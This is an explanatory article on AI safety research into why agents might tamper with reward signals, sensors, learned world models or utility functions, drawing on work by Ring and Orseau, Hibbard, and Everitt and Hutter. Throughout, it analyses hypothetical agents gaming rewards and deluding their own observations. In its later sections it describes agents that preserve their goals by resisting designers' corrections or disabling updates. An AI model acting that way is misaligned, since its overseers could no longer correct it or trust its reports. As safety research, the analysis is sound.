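# Incentives to tamper with a learned world model or a learned utility function

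## Agents that value outcomes in a learned model of the world

In decision theory and reinforcement learning, an agent is a system that picks actions to raise a numerical score. Its designers usually want the score to track some state of the world, such as whether a floor is clean. The agent cannot observe that state directly. It has sensor readings, and often a reward signal that a person or a program computes, and a capable agent may find it easier to alter these than to do the work. Researchers call this wireheading or reward tampering. One proposed remedy is to let the agent learn a model of the world and to define its utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome, over the states in that model. The agent then gains nothing by covering its camera with a picture of a clean floor, because its model still includes the dirty floor behind the picture.

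This remedy leaves open whether the agent would tamper with the model, which its actions can also affect. Some researchers hold that an agent that judges plans by its present model and goals has no reason to corrupt either. Others reply that such an agent still has reasons to control what it will believe and pursue later. A third group studies whether agents that are still learning their utility function from people would steer what they learn.

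### How such an agent chooses

Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), give the usual picture in its barest form. They start from AIXI, an idealised and uncomputable agent that takes every computable environment as a possibility. At each step the agent outputs an action and receives an observation, and the growing list of both is its history. The agent has a prior probability for each environment and discards the environments that the history contradicts. It then chooses by a recursion:

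v(h) = w · u(h) + max over a of v(ha)

v(ha) = sum over o of ρ(o | ha) · v(hao)

Here h is the history, u the utility function, w a weight for how much that time step counts, and ρ(o | ha) the probability of observation o once the agent has taken action a. The value of a history is its own utility plus the value of the best action available from there, and the value of an action is the average value of the histories it might lead to. Most of what follows depends on u, especially on what it takes as its input.

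No practical agent carries its whole history around. Everitt and Hutter (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, describe agents that compress it into a belief state, a summary that keeps whatever bears on the future. The component that produces the summary and predicts from it is the world model (they call it the predictive model). The summary is good enough when

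P(future observations | full history, policy) = P(future observations | belief state, policy),

where a policy is a rule for choosing actions. A belief state can be a list of probabilities, one for each possible hidden state of the world. It can also be the internal state of a recurrent neural network, which is much harder for a person to interpret.

Suppose a cleaning robot assigns probability 0.9 to the floor being dirty. If it vacuums, its world model predicts a clean floor with probability 0.95 and a camera image of a clean floor with the same probability. If it tapes a photograph of a clean floor over the lens, the model predicts a clean image with certainty and a clean floor with probability 0.1. A utility function that is defined over camera images scores the plans 0.95 and 1, so the robot covers the lens. With the same world model and predictions, a utility function that is defined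 over the state of the floor scores them 0.95 and 0.1, so the robot vacuums.

A reward signal is easier to tamper with than an image, because the robot has only one number to change. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) imagine programmers who press a button whenever AIXI does something they like. An agent that understands the situation does better by seizing the button than by working out what the programmers want. Building the button into the agent as a black box, even one that punishes interference, does not help, because the agent still gains by controlling the box. Running the predicted outcomes of each plan through the box before acting does help, because the box then gives a low score to the plan to hack it. They call this second kind of agent an observation-utility maximiser, a term they take from Daniel Dewey.

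That solves the problem with the button, but whether it solves the problem with the camera depends on the utility function's inputs. If the inputs are only observations, false observations can still easily produce a high utility.

### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau made the point with a hypothetical delusion box, a part of the environment that sits between the agent's senses and the inner environment, where the real events happen. Each action combines an ordinary act on the inner environment with a program for the box to run. At first the program passes observations through unchanged. The agent does not know in advance that the box exists, but it learns by exploring, and its probability for the box, P(box), can rise as high as is necessary for the argument.

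Take first the reinforcement-learning agent, whose utility is a reward between 0 and 1 that arrives as part of each observation. If the box exists, the agent can program it to show a reward of 1 for ever. Let r̄ be the average reward the agent expects from honest work. Ring and Orseau bound the two options as follows:

value of using the box > P(box) · 1

value of not using it < P(box) · r̄ + (1 − P(box)) · 1

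The agent therefore switches to the box by the time P(box) exceeds 1/(2 − r̄). This threshold is 0.5 if the agent expects no reward from honest work, about 0.67 if r̄ is 0.5, and about 0.91 if r̄ is 0.9. The agent has nothing to gain from the box only if honest work already earns the maximum reward. It may switch earlier than these thresholds suggest, because the bounds assume that in worlds without the box, seeking it earns nothing and honest work earns the maximum reward.

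An agent that computes its own utility from its observations has no incentive to tamper with a reward button, but it can still gain by tampering with its observations. Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking agent gets utility 1 when its observations satisfy a goal, and this value halves with each step of delay. Suppose the delusion box needs at least m steps to display observations that satisfy the goal, and actually achieving the goal takes n steps. The agent then uses the box if P(box), the probability it assigns to the box working, exceeds 2 to the power m − n. If the box saves ten steps, that threshold is about one in a thousand. Ring and Orseau also considered an agent that seeks predictable inputs, which uses the box, and one that seeks knowledge, which does not in the long run.

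The deluded reinforcement-learning agent alters only its reward and still receives accurate information about everything else, whereas the deluded goal-seeking agent has to overwrite its observations and so loses that information. The reinforcement-learning agent need not be passive, either. Ring and Orseau also let the environment rewrite the agent's code, and found that, in a simplified case, the optimal reinforcement-learning agent behaves exactly like an agent whose only aim is to preserve its own program, because its reward is already fixed at the maximum and it has nothing else to work for. They present their results as "statements" with "arguments" and claim full proofs only in places, but the comparison of values above is simple enough to check by hand.

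Defining utility over observations can be partly defended, because the utility function could take in the whole record of actions and observations, which would show that the agent had just taped over its lens. Everitt and Hutter point out that whenever some deterministic policy reliably does the task, such a function exists, namely one that rewards the agent only as long as it has followed that policy. They concede that this has little practical use, since anyone able to write that function could usually write the policy itself.

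### What remains open to influence

In 2012, Bill Hibbard proposed defining an agent's utility function over its learned model of the world. The agent uses observations to keep its beliefs accurate, and it computes utility from those beliefs rather than directly from the observations. For the computed utility to track the world, the world model must work properly and the evidence that reaches it must be reliable. If the utility function is learned from data about what people want, the utility learner must work properly too. An agent that acts in the world may be able to influence the model, the evidence or the learner.

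Household finances offer an everyday example of each. A man who wants to feel solvent can alter his world model by changing a formula in his budgeting spreadsheet so that the same bank statements add up to a surplus. Or he can leave the formula alone and keep the evidence out by not opening his credit-card bill. An agent that learns its utility function is like a daughter who manages her father's savings according to his wishes. She can make her job easier by asking whether he *really* wants to travel at his age and recording his answer.

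In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent with one subsystem that forms beliefs and another that uses those beliefs to measure its own success. If the second becomes much more capable than the first, it may try to fool the first. They call this a straw design, and real systems need not divide so neatly. Everitt and Hutter give a hypothetical example of tampering with evidence, in which a self-driving car finds a bug in its GPS receiver that makes it appear to be at its destination, and stops driving. For agents that learn a utility function, Demski and Garrabrant imagine a drug that makes people care only about taking it. An agent that correctly locates value in human preferences could still have an incentive to give people the drug, because their new preferences would be easy to satisfy.

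An agent may be able to do these things without having a reason to. Much of the argument about whether it would have one uses a kind of diagram.

### Reading a causal influence diagram

A causal influence diagram is a graph with three types of node. Square decision nodes represent the agent's choices, diamond-shaped utility nodes represent the quantities whose sum it tries to maximise, and round chance nodes represent everything else. A solid arrow into a chance or utility node shows causal influence. A dotted arrow into a decision node is an information link, which shows something the agent knows when it chooses. The agent can base a decision only on what it knows through these links. A full model also assigns probabilities to the chance and utility nodes, but the reader can learn a good deal from the arrows alone.

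*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) considers a system that recommends posts and earns utility from clicks. The choice of posts affects clicks both directly and by changing the user's opinions, so the diagram contains the path posts → influenced opinions → clicks. The user's original opinions come earlier in the diagram, so the choice of posts cannot affect them.

The main rule for reading these diagrams is that influencing X can be an instrumental goal only if X lies on a directed path from a decision to a utility. An instrumental goal is something the agent can cause that in turn raises its expected utility. Influenced opinions lie on such a path, but original opinions do not. The formal test supposes that the agent makes its best choice, but X takes the value it would have had under some other choice and nothing else is changed. If expected utility can change as a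 result, the agent has an incentive to control X. Without a directed path, either the decision cannot affect X, so the swapped value equals the original, or X cannot affect utility, so the swap makes no difference. The agent has no incentive to control X in either case, which proves that the path is necessary.

The test covers only the changes an agent makes as a means to its goal, and ignores side effects. Everitt and colleagues suggest rewarding the recommender for the clicks that a separately trained model of the user's original preferences would predict. The recommender then gets no reward for changing the user's opinions, though it may still change them by accident.

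If every path from X to a utility passes through an information link into one of the agent's own later actions, the only reason to influence X is to make it more informative. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, give the example of a system that reads the step count on a fitness tracker and recommends a daily calorie intake, with the user's fitness as its utility. The tracker's firmware affects fitness only through the recommendation. A system able to change the firmware would therefore gain from making the count more accurate but not from inflating it, since a false count leads to bad advice and lower fitness. Physical activity, however, raises fitness by a route that bypasses the recommendation, so the system would benefit from controlling it directly. Everitt and Hutter use the term "tampering incentive" only for direct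 incentives of this kind that the agent is able to act on.

Readers can also delete any information link that could not improve the decision. If the tracker displays a walking distance estimated from the step count alone, an agent that already sees the step count learns nothing from the estimate and has no reason to influence it.

The rules can show that an incentive is absent, but not that one is present. Everitt, Carey and colleagues show that for every diagram with a path from decision through X to utility, the incentive exists under some assignment of probabilities. It may vanish under others, which is why they say that a diagram "admits" an incentive. The arrows also don't show which of two incentives is stronger. The proofs cover only diagrams with a single decision. Diagrams of tampering usually contain several, and Everitt and Hutter apply the rules to those too.

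A finding of "no incentive" can also be wrong if the diagram is missing an arrow for a real influence. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues mention that the right sequence of moves can make a Super Mario game run arbitrary code, an influence that few designers would think to include. The method also treats the system as a competent maximiser. In *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams*, Everitt, Kumar and colleagues (2019) defend this as a good way to predict the behaviour of increasingly capable systems, but they acknowledge that it offers little insight into limited rationality and doesn't fit well when an agent modifies itself to become less goal-directed.

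### Rocks and diamonds

Everitt and Hutter test each of their agent designs on one small example, a grid of tiles on which the agent can push rocks and diamonds. The task is to bring diamonds, and no rocks, to a goal area. In the basic version, the reward at each step is the number of diamonds in the goal area minus the number of rocks there.

To study tampering they make the reward function part of the grid. Two reward parameters, one for diamonds and one for rocks, each take the value +1 or −1, and

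reward = (diamond parameter × diamonds in the goal area) + (rock parameter × rocks in the goal area).

Each parameter has its own tile and flips sign when the agent stands on that tile. Another tile represents the user, and visiting it sets the parameters to their intended values, +1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks. The parameters start out wrong, so rocks earn the reward instead of diamonds. The designers intend the agent to leave the parameter tiles alone and not to avoid the user. The grid's rules enforce neither condition. Whether the agent has tampered depends on these intentions, because without them a parameter tile would be just another tile that affects the score.

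A standard reward maximiser, which adds up whatever reward it will actually receive, sets both parameters to +1 and then collects everything. One diamond and one rock in the goal area cancel out under both the intended values and the faulty starting values, but with both parameters at +1 they give a reward of 2 at every step. In the diagram, the first action affects the next reward by two routes. The route the designers want goes through the state of the grid, which includes the positions of the diamonds. The other goes through the reward parameters, which therefore lie on a directed path from decision to utility. Under the main rule, this means only that tampering *may* be an instrumental goal. Everitt and Hutter note, as an exception, that the agent would gain nothing by changing a reward function that already gave every state the maximum reward.

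In a variant of the grid, the agent can tamper with its own observations. It sees only four tiles, above and to the right of itself, and its reward is the number of diamonds in its latest view of the goal area. Stepping on a special tile adds a fake diamond to part of that view, and the fake stays there as the agent moves. The agent gets the most reward by filling its view with fakes and walking to the goal area. Because the agent and its reward function share the same view, the fakes also hide things the agent may need to see, which somewhat weakens the incentive to tamper. If the reward function had its own camera, the agent could cover that camera without blocking its own view.

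## The view that judging plans by present beliefs and goals removes the incentive

The agent in the rocks-and-diamonds grid tampers with its reward function because it counts all the reward it will actually receive, including reward from an altered function. Several researchers argue that a planner has no reason to tamper if it judges each plan by the goals and beliefs it has when it chooses. Such a planner may foresee that a plan would leave it with an easier goal or more optimistic beliefs, but neither change raises the plan's score, because the planner scores the plan using its present goal and beliefs.

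*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2015) describes a man who holds a syringe of an addictive drug and imagines his life as an addict. He cares about his health, family, friends and work, and he knows that he would neglect them all if he were addicted. He therefore rejects the drug, regardless of what he would think of that decision as an addict.

The idea goes back at least to the Gödel machine, which the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber designed in the 2000s. This program can rewrite any part of its own code, including its utility function, but only after proving that the rewrite will bring strictly more utility. The proof uses the machine's current utility function, so a rewrite must be, in Schmidhuber's words, "useful according to the present utility function". A rewrite that gave every outcome the maximum score would usually fail this test, because the machine would then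 stop pursuing its present goals. Everitt and Hutter think Schmidhuber may have been the first to encounter the problem of reward-function tampering.

### Hibbard's two steps

In Ring and Orseau's recursion for choosing actions, the utility u can be any function of the history h. Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, keeps the recursion and has the agent compute u in two steps. The agent begins by inferring a model of its environment. The candidates are programs that may contain chance steps, and the agent picks the most probable one:

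λ(h) = the program q that maximises P(h | q) · ρ(q)

Here P(h | q) is the probability that q would produce the observations in h given the actions in h. The prior ρ(q) halves with every extra bit in the program's length. Suppose the agent has observed 1, 0, 1. A program that outputs 1 with probability 0.8 gives this history a probability of 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.128, and a program that simulates a fair coin gives it 0.125. If the fair-coin program is even one bit shorter, the agent picks it, though more observations could reverse that.

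The agent then computes utility from the hidden states of the program it picked. Call that program q0, and let z be one possible history of its internal states:

u(h) = sum over z of P(z | h, q0) · u_q0(h, z)

The agent scores each way the hidden part of the world could have gone, and weights each score by how probable that outcome is given everything the agent has done and observed. The agent's own actions have to be part of h, because otherwise it could not take into account that it had blocked its own view.

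Hibbard compares this with his concern for his dogs. He cannot see them, but he believes they are resting in the kitchen and judges from this mental picture that they are reasonably happy. Watching a film changes what he sees but not his view of how the dogs are, because he knows films are make-believe.

Designers must write the utility function before the agent has learned its model, so they cannot refer to the model's variables directly. Instead they supply a description, such as "1 when John Smith is healthy, and 0 otherwise", and an algorithm searches the learned model for something that matches. If nothing matches, the agent fails or keeps exploring. Hibbard therefore does not expect the method to work in arbitrary environments, but he does expect it to work in the physical world, because designers know enough about it to write usable descriptions. The agent first goes through a training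 period with a different utility function that makes it learn about its environment, then switches to the one its designers care about.

### Two agents that leave the delusion box alone

Hibbard's first example has three hidden variables, s, r and v, each of them true or false. They change at every step by these rules:

new s = (old r xor old v) with probability 0.99, and the opposite value with probability 0.01

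new r = old s

new v = old r

Xor gives "true" when exactly one of its two inputs is true. The agent has one sensor for s and one for v, but none for r. It also has a switch that acts as a simple delusion box. While the switch is on, both sensors display whatever values the agent chooses. At each step the agent also guesses the value of r, and it gets utility 1 if the guess is correct and 0 otherwise.

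The agent first has to discover that r exists. With the switch off, its two sensors usually run through a repeating cycle of seven readings. Two true-or-false variables have only four joint values, so something else must track the position in the cycle. If the agent turns the switch on for a few steps and then off again, the cycle usually resumes as if it had never stopped, so the count must continue outside the sensors. Hibbard wrote a short program that tried 1,458 combinations of simple rules and starting values, and only the true rules reproduced the sequence. He argues, without claiming a proof, that after enough training the agent will almost certainly have learned the true model, though a run of coincidences could still mislead it.

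The proof that this agent leaves the switch off is short. Utility depends on a single hidden variable, so the sum over hidden histories shrinks to one probability:

u(h) = P(r is true | h, q0) if the agent guesses "true"

u(h) = P(r is false | h, q0) if the agent guesses "false"

An agent with no information about r gets 0.5 whichever way it guesses. To do better, it needs its sensors to push one of these probabilities towards 1. Its model predicts that with the switch on, it will see only the values it has chosen and miss the occasional random flip of s. This will make its estimates of r worse, so plans that use the switch score lower.

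Under the rules, r is always the previous value of s, so an agent that has watched throughout knows r for certain. If it turns the switch on for one step, its next guess is right with probability 0.99. If it leaves the switch on, its accuracy falls towards 0.5. In his book, Hibbard gives 0.99 for an agent that never uses the switch, which looks like a slip but doesn't affect the result.

In Hibbard's other example, utility depends on a variable that the agent can observe but has to predict one step ahead. The variable keeps its value for four steps and then takes a random one. An agent that observes the variable always predicts correctly on three steps out of four and is right half the time on the fourth, so it averages (3 + 0.5) / 4 = 0.875, compared with 0.5 for an agent that permanently overrides its sensor.

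Hibbard generalises from these cases that, to maximise utility, an agent has to "sharpen the probabilities" in its estimate of the hidden state, so it must keep observing. This argument is strongest when the agent must act on its estimates, as in both examples, where utility comes from matching a guess to a hidden variable. A cleaning robot that has finished its work for the day gains nothing by looking at the floor again, since looking does not make the floor cleaner, but it also gains nothing by covering its camera.

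Hibbard concedes that an agent would be similarly indifferent in a deterministic world. Once it has learned an accurate model of that world, it can predict everything without looking, so it places no extra value on observation. In the later book, he replies that our universe is fundamentally random and no agent will ever predict it perfectly. He also concedes that he has given two examples and no proof that any broad class of agents avoids self-delusion. In these examples, the agent's actions never affect the hidden variables, and no action can alter the model or the procedure that learns it. The examples therefore show that an agent can have good reason not to corrupt its evidence, but they do not test whether it would corrupt its utility function.

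### Why such an agent would not rewrite its utility function

For that question Hibbard offers a proof, his Proposition 4. He gives every choice two parts, an action and the policy that the agent will follow from then on. The new policy may pursue a different goal. The value of a policy π after history h is

v(π, h) = u(h) + γ · v(π′, ha′)

where a′ is the action that π picks, π′ is the policy that π picks as its successor, and γ is a discount between 0 and 1. The value after an action is, as in Ring and Orseau's recursion, an average over the observations that might follow. The agent, π*, always picks the action and successor with the highest value. Hibbard shows that it always picks itself as successor.

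After any history and observation, π* chooses the best available action and successor policy by the same measure, and its options include whatever π′ would choose. So π′ is never worth more than π* after any observation. The value after an action is an average over observations, so taking an action and switching to π′ cannot be worth more than taking the same action and keeping π*.

The proof assumes that the discount is constant and that the agent changes its policy only for a strict improvement. Without the second assumption, the agent might switch to an equally good policy. Hibbard adds in his book that the agent must have enough computing power to evaluate the formulas. The proof also assumes that nothing in the environment can read or alter the agent's program. Others who could read the program might treat the agent better if it had a different one. Everitt and Hutter make a similar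 assumption when they draw no arrow from the reward parameters to the rest of the world. They mention that this assumption can fail when agents read each other's code, because an agent may then need to change its reward function to make a good contract.

The result depends on using the same u throughout the formula. The agent may consider a successor with another utility function, but it uses u to score what that successor would do. Hibbard points out that this holds for any u, not only for utility functions defined over a model. A reward-maximising agent that met the assumptions would also keep its utility function, but it would still use the delusion box. Protection against the box has to come from defining u over hidden states.

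### Scoring future states with the present reward function

Everitt and Hutter apply the same idea to agents whose reward function is part of the world. Let S_t be the state of the world at time t, apart from the reward function, and let Θ_t be the reward parameters at that time, such as the +1 and −1 on the tiles of their grid. When a standard reinforcement-learning agent chooses at time k, it picks the plan with the highest expected value of

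sum over t of R(S_t; Θ_t),

where t runs from k to the end of the episode. A current-reward-function agent picks the plan with the highest expected value of

sum over t of R(S_t; Θ_k).

Only the subscript of Θ changes. The agent now scores every future state with the parameters that apply when it chooses, regardless of which parameters will apply later.

When the grid's parameters are at their intended values, a plan that puts one diamond in the goal area earns 1 at each step under either formula. The standard agent prefers to flip the rock parameter and bring in a rock as well, for a reward of 2. The current-reward-function agent scores the same diamond and rock by the current parameters, as 1 − 1 = 0, so it prefers the plan with only the diamond. In the causal diagram, Θ_k comes before the action at time k, and no path leads from that action to Θ_k.

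To plan this way, the agent must apply its reward function to states it has only predicted. Everitt and Hutter think this will often be feasible, because in most systems a computer program calculates the reward, and the agent could run that program on predicted states. They warn against a similar-looking design, used in many agents, in which the agent learns to predict future rewards from past ones and plans with those predictions. If such an agent walks over a parameter tile by accident a few times, it may learn that this raises its reward and start doing it on purpose.

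A designer could also have the agent use its *initial* reward function throughout, a variant that Everitt and colleagues mention in their survey of safety frameworks. The agent would then need to remember that function. Everitt and Hutter observe that it would really be optimising its current memory of the function, so they analyse it in much the same way.

If the present parameters are wrong, a current-reward-function agent will pursue the wrong thing. For example, if they reward collecting rocks in a grid world, it collects rocks. The agent may also have reasons to preserve its present parameters, depending on whether it plans for its later selves acting on different ones (a change-considering agent) or plans as if they would not (a change-ignoring agent).

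### The 2019 argument against belief tampering

Everitt and Hutter adopt Hibbard's proposal under the name "model-based rewards". Their agent simulates the future states each plan would produce and applies the reward function to those states, so it gets no reward for pasting fake diamonds into its view. The designers still have to connect the reward function to the right part of the agent's belief state. This may be difficult, since the belief state may not clearly separate diamonds from pictures of diamonds, and its format may change as the agent learns.

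Even if designers overcome these difficulties, rewards now depend on beliefs, so an agent might try to change its beliefs. Everitt and Hutter compare this worry to Robert Nozick's experience machine, a thought experiment in which a person can choose to believe that the world is perfect.

In the August 2019 version of their paper, they answer that the agents they consider have no reason to do this, because an agent chooses its action using its present beliefs, and the action can alter only later ones. Suppose a plan to gather diamonds would put three in the goal area, while a plan to tamper would put none there but convince the agent that there were ten. If the agent's present model is accurate, it predicts three diamonds from gathering and none from tampering. The agent therefore gathers diamonds, because the belief it would later have after tampering doesn't affect its choice.

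The paper concludes that none of its agents has an incentive to tamper with its own beliefs (Claim 11). It also concludes that agents with model-based rewards have no incentive to tamper with the *input* to their reward function, because that input consists of their beliefs (Claim 12).

The argument depends on what the agent values. A man who wants to *be* solvent gains nothing by changing the formula in his budgeting spreadsheet, because he can foresee that he will owe the same money, but a man who wants to *feel* solvent does gain by it. Everitt and Hutter describe how to build an agent like the second man. The agent predicts its own future mental states instead of future states of the world, works out from them what it will then believe about the world, and assigns rewards to those beliefs. In the diamond example, this agent would score the tampering plan at ten and the gathering plan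 at three.

### A diagram with a memory that the agent can change

Everitt and Hutter also look for support in a causal influence diagram, but beliefs are awkward to draw. The diagram already represents what the agent believes about its environment, so a node for those beliefs would have to contain the whole diagram. They use a node for the agent's memory as a stand-in. Normally the memory at time 2 is an accurate record of what happened at time 1, but in this diagram the agent's first action can change it. The relevant path is

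first action → memory at time 2 → second action → state at time 3 → reward at time 3

and the arrow from the memory to the second action is an information link. Every path from the memory to a later reward passes through that link. By the rule for information links, the agent's only reason to influence its memory is therefore to make it more informative. If it erased an inconvenient fact, it would choose its second action on worse information and could expect no more reward for it.

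Everitt and Hutter say that the diagram covers many types of belief tampering but not all. An agent's beliefs depend on its memory and on how it interprets that memory. The diagram covers changes to the memory, such as deleting a bank statement. It has no node for changes to the interpretation, such as editing the spreadsheet's formula, which alters what the man concludes from the same record. The case against this second kind of change therefore rests on the verbal argument.

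The claims are also limited to agents that plan with a model. Everitt and Hutter allow that the question may be subtler for agents that learn which actions work well without predicting their outcomes. They use "agent" to mean the planner and the world model together, and a planner considered separately may still gain by exploiting errors in the world model.

### Which model scores the future

Everitt and Hutter call it essential that rewards depend on the *current* agent's beliefs about future states, not the *future* agent's. Hibbard's 2012 paper does not specify which of these his agent uses. It defines the model as λ(h), but in the recursion h can be the history so far or any longer history the agent is considering. The agent might therefore score every future with today's best model, or each future with the model it would have inferred by then. The two examples do not show which it does,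 because in both the agent has already learned an accurate model.

The difference matters while the agent is uncertain. Suppose two programs fit a cleaning robot's history. The floor is dirty according to the leading program, which has probability 0.6, and clean according to its rival, which has probability 0.4. The robot can run a test that does not touch the floor. The test comes out positive with probability 0.5 if the leading program is right and 0.9 if the rival is right. A positive result would raise the rival's probability to 0.36 / 0.66, or about 0.55, and make it the robot's best model.

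A clean floor scores 1 and a dirty one scores 0. If the robot scores each future with the model it will have by then, running the test has an expected score of 0.5, because its present model predicts a positive result half the time. Not running the test scores 0. The robot therefore has a reason to run the test even though the test cleans nothing. If it scores every future with its present model, both options score 0 and the robot no longer has this reason.

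In his later book, Hibbard has the agent use its current model, λ(h_m), learned from the history so far, h_m, to score every longer history h that continues it. The utility function now takes both histories as arguments, u(h_m, h). Future observations still count as evidence about hidden states, but the agent interprets them with its current model. On this point, Hibbard's agent fits the argument that Everitt and Hutter later made.

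Hibbard also applies the principle to people. An agent that computes its utility from human values could score well by altering people to make them easier to please. He therefore has the agent predict how people as they are now would rate each possible future.

But the agent's current model is only an approximation, and so is any utility function the agent computes from it. Human values also change, and Hibbard thinks it would be a catastrophe if AI systems ran the world to serve our old ones. He therefore wants the agent to update its model and utility function regularly, perhaps at every step. These updates are a fixed part of the agent's program, so the agent does not choose them for their expected utility. He says improvements to the agent's predictions are built in the same way, so Proposition 4 does not rule them out.

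But an agent that scores the future with today's utility function may expect to do better, by that function, if the function is never updated. Hibbard warns that it might "act to eliminate the utility function updates from its definition". One of his remedies is to build two agents. The first learns a model but cannot act, and the second acts on what the first has learned. Letting the first agent learn for longer gives the second a more accurate utility function to start with. The second agent will still need updates later, and it could have a reason to prevent them.

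## The view that agents keep a reason to control their later models and goals

An agent that scores every plan with its present goal and beliefs gains nothing by deceiving itself. It may still care what its later goal and beliefs will be, because they will determine how it acts. A man saving for a house may expect that by spring he will want a sports car instead, so he puts the money in an account that he cannot open until autumn. He judges the future only by what he wants today, so he has a reason to restrict what he can do in the spring.

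In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain tendencies, which he called drives, unless something explicitly counteracts them. One is a drive to preserve their goals. An agent is more likely to achieve a goal if its later versions also pursue it, so it has a reason to keep that goal. Hibbard noted that his proof, in which an agent always picks itself as its successor, agrees with Omohundro. He took the result as reassurance that an agent would not corrupt its own utility function. But by the same reasoning, the agent has a motive to stop anyone else from changing that function, including designers who have found a mistake in it.

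### Three ways to score a change of goal

In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) formalised Omohundro's argument and looked for situations where it fails. In their model, each action combines something the agent does in the world with a choice of the utility function it will have at the next step. The agent can install any utility function at any time, without penalty. Real agents would have less freedom to change their utility functions, so if an agent keeps its own under these conditions, real agents should too.

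Their example is an agent that plays chess by typing moves into a text interface and receives a reward between 0 and 1 after each move. It discovers a bug that lets it type a command which makes its utility function return 1 in every situation. Whether it types the command depends on how it calculates the value of a plan. Let t be the present step, h_k the history up to the end of step k, u_k the utility function the agent has at step k, and γ the discount. The three agents maximise these quantities, where k runs from t onwards:

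hedonistic: expected sum of γ^(k−t) · u_{k+1}(h_k), if the present policy chooses every action

ignorant: expected sum of γ^(k−t) · u_t(h_k), if the present policy chooses every action

realistic: expected sum of γ^(k−t) · u_t(h_k), if each later policy chooses the actions in its own time

The hedonistic agent evaluates each future step with the utility function it will have at that step. The other two agents evaluate every step with their present utility function, but only the realistic agent accounts for how a new utility function will change its actions.

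Suppose the discount is 0.9, good play earns an average of 0.6 per move, and a player that no longer cares about winning earns 0.1. The agent can make one more good move as it changes its goal. The plans then have these values:

| Agent | Keep the goal | Make every outcome score 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 6 | 10 |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic | 6 | 1.5 |

The hedonistic agent types the command. Everitt, Filan and colleagues prove that always installing the constant function is optimal by this agent's standard, because it earns the highest possible score, 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 here. They warn that in the worst case such an agent would care only about surviving to keep receiving its score.

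The ignorant agent is indifferent to changing its utility function, because it assumes it will keep playing well regardless. It has no reason to look for the command, to avoid typing it by accident, or to avoid damaging its own circuits. Designers who treat an agent as separate from its environment typically build this kind of agent.

The realistic agent foresees that changing its goal would make it stop trying to win, so it leaves the goal alone. The proof shows that if the agent's initial policy is optimal, every later policy it adopts will also act optimally by the original utility function in all the situations the agent reaches. This result is stronger than Hibbard's, which assumes that an agent changes its policy only for a strict improvement, whereas the 2016 proof lets the agent break ties in any way. The 2016 paper also notes that Hibbard's result holds for ignorant agents. An ignorant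 agent never sees a strict improvement in changing its goal, so under Hibbard's rule it never does, even though it does not understand what it would lose.

The theorem assumes that neither the utility function nor the agent's predictions depend on the modifications. It also covers only changes to the agent, so the realistic chess player might still alter the chessboard program to make it report wins.

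Even where the theorem holds, Everitt, Filan and colleagues list three ways a realistic agent can cause trouble. If its designers wrote the wrong utility function, it will resist their attempts to correct it. If its utility function is supposed to change as it learns, it may turn itself into an agent that does not learn. And if its program makes it explore, by sometimes trying actions that look inferior, it may keep its goal but remove that part of the program, because exploring usually lowers expected utility. It could then get stuck with a wrong world model.

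### Planning for a later self with another goal

Everitt and Hutter study the same problem in agents that score predicted states with their current reward function. Such an agent can be time-inconsistent, meaning it starts a plan and then works against it because its reward function has changed. In the rocks-and-diamonds grid, if the parameters first reward both objects and later only diamonds, the agent may push rocks into the goal area and then push them out again to make room.

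One way to analyse this is to treat the agent at each step as a separate agent with its own goal. The present agent then has to assume something about what its successors will do, and the two designs differ in what they assume.

A change-considering agent correctly predicts what its later selves will choose by working backwards from the last decision. For each state and reward function it might have by then, it works out which action its last self would choose. It uses these answers to work out what the self before that would choose, and so on back to the present. It then picks the action that leads to the best outcome according to its current reward function.

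A change-ignoring agent plans as if all its later actions would serve its present reward function, even though its later selves will follow a new function if the present one changes. The man with the savings is change-considering when he locks the money away. If he were change-ignoring, he would leave it in his current account because he would assume that he will still want the house in spring.

The causal diagram for the change-considering agent contains this path:

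first action → reward function at time 2 → second action → state at time 3 → reward at time 3, as scored by the reward function at time 1

Suppose the first agent wants a diamond in the goal area at time 3, and this requires one more push at time 2. If its first action takes it across a parameter tile, its successor may not want to make that push. The first agent therefore has a reason to control the reward function at time 2, although it will never use that function to score anything.

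The rule for information links does not apply to this path, even though it passes through an action, because the second action may serve a different goal. In this analysis, that action therefore belongs to a different agent, and the first agent can gain by steering it.

The change-ignoring agent plans with a different diagram, in which its present reward function governs the second action. The reward function at time 2 is then irrelevant to choosing that action, so the information link between them can be removed. Without that link, no path leads from the reward function at time 2 to any reward the first agent cares about.

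In the 2021 version of their paper, Everitt and Hutter claim that a change-considering agent may have an instrumental goal of preserving its reward function, and that a change-ignoring agent has no instrumental goal of influencing its reward function (Claims 2 and 3).

### Three assumptions about the reward function

The 2021 analysis assumes that the reward function is private, uninformative and state-based. If any of these assumptions is false, the diagram is missing an arrow, and even a change-ignoring agent may have a reason to influence its reward function.

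*Private* means that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's own actions. Suppose a trader can read the parameters in the grid and gives extra diamonds only to agents that value rocks. The reward function at time 2 then affects the state at time 3 directly. An agent that wants diamonds could gain by changing its rock parameter. It would expect to keep pursuing diamonds afterwards because it ignores how the change affects its later choices.

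*Uninformative* means that the agent cannot learn anything useful about the state of the world from its later reward function. The reward function would be informative if the user changed the rock parameter whenever a rock was blocking a corridor that the agent could not see. The agent could then choose better routes by looking at the parameter, so it would have a reason to make the parameter a more reliable signal, for instance by visiting the user more often.

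*State-based* means that rewards depend on the rest of the world and not on the reward function itself. If the current reward function gave a bonus for having a particular reward function later, the agent would have a direct reason to adopt that later function.

### When the world model changes

In the 2021 version, Everitt and Hutter call a reward belief-based if the agent computes it from its belief state. If a new world model represents beliefs differently, the reward function may interpret them incorrectly. In their example, one model encodes 90% confidence as (0.9, 0.1) and another as (0.1, 0.9).

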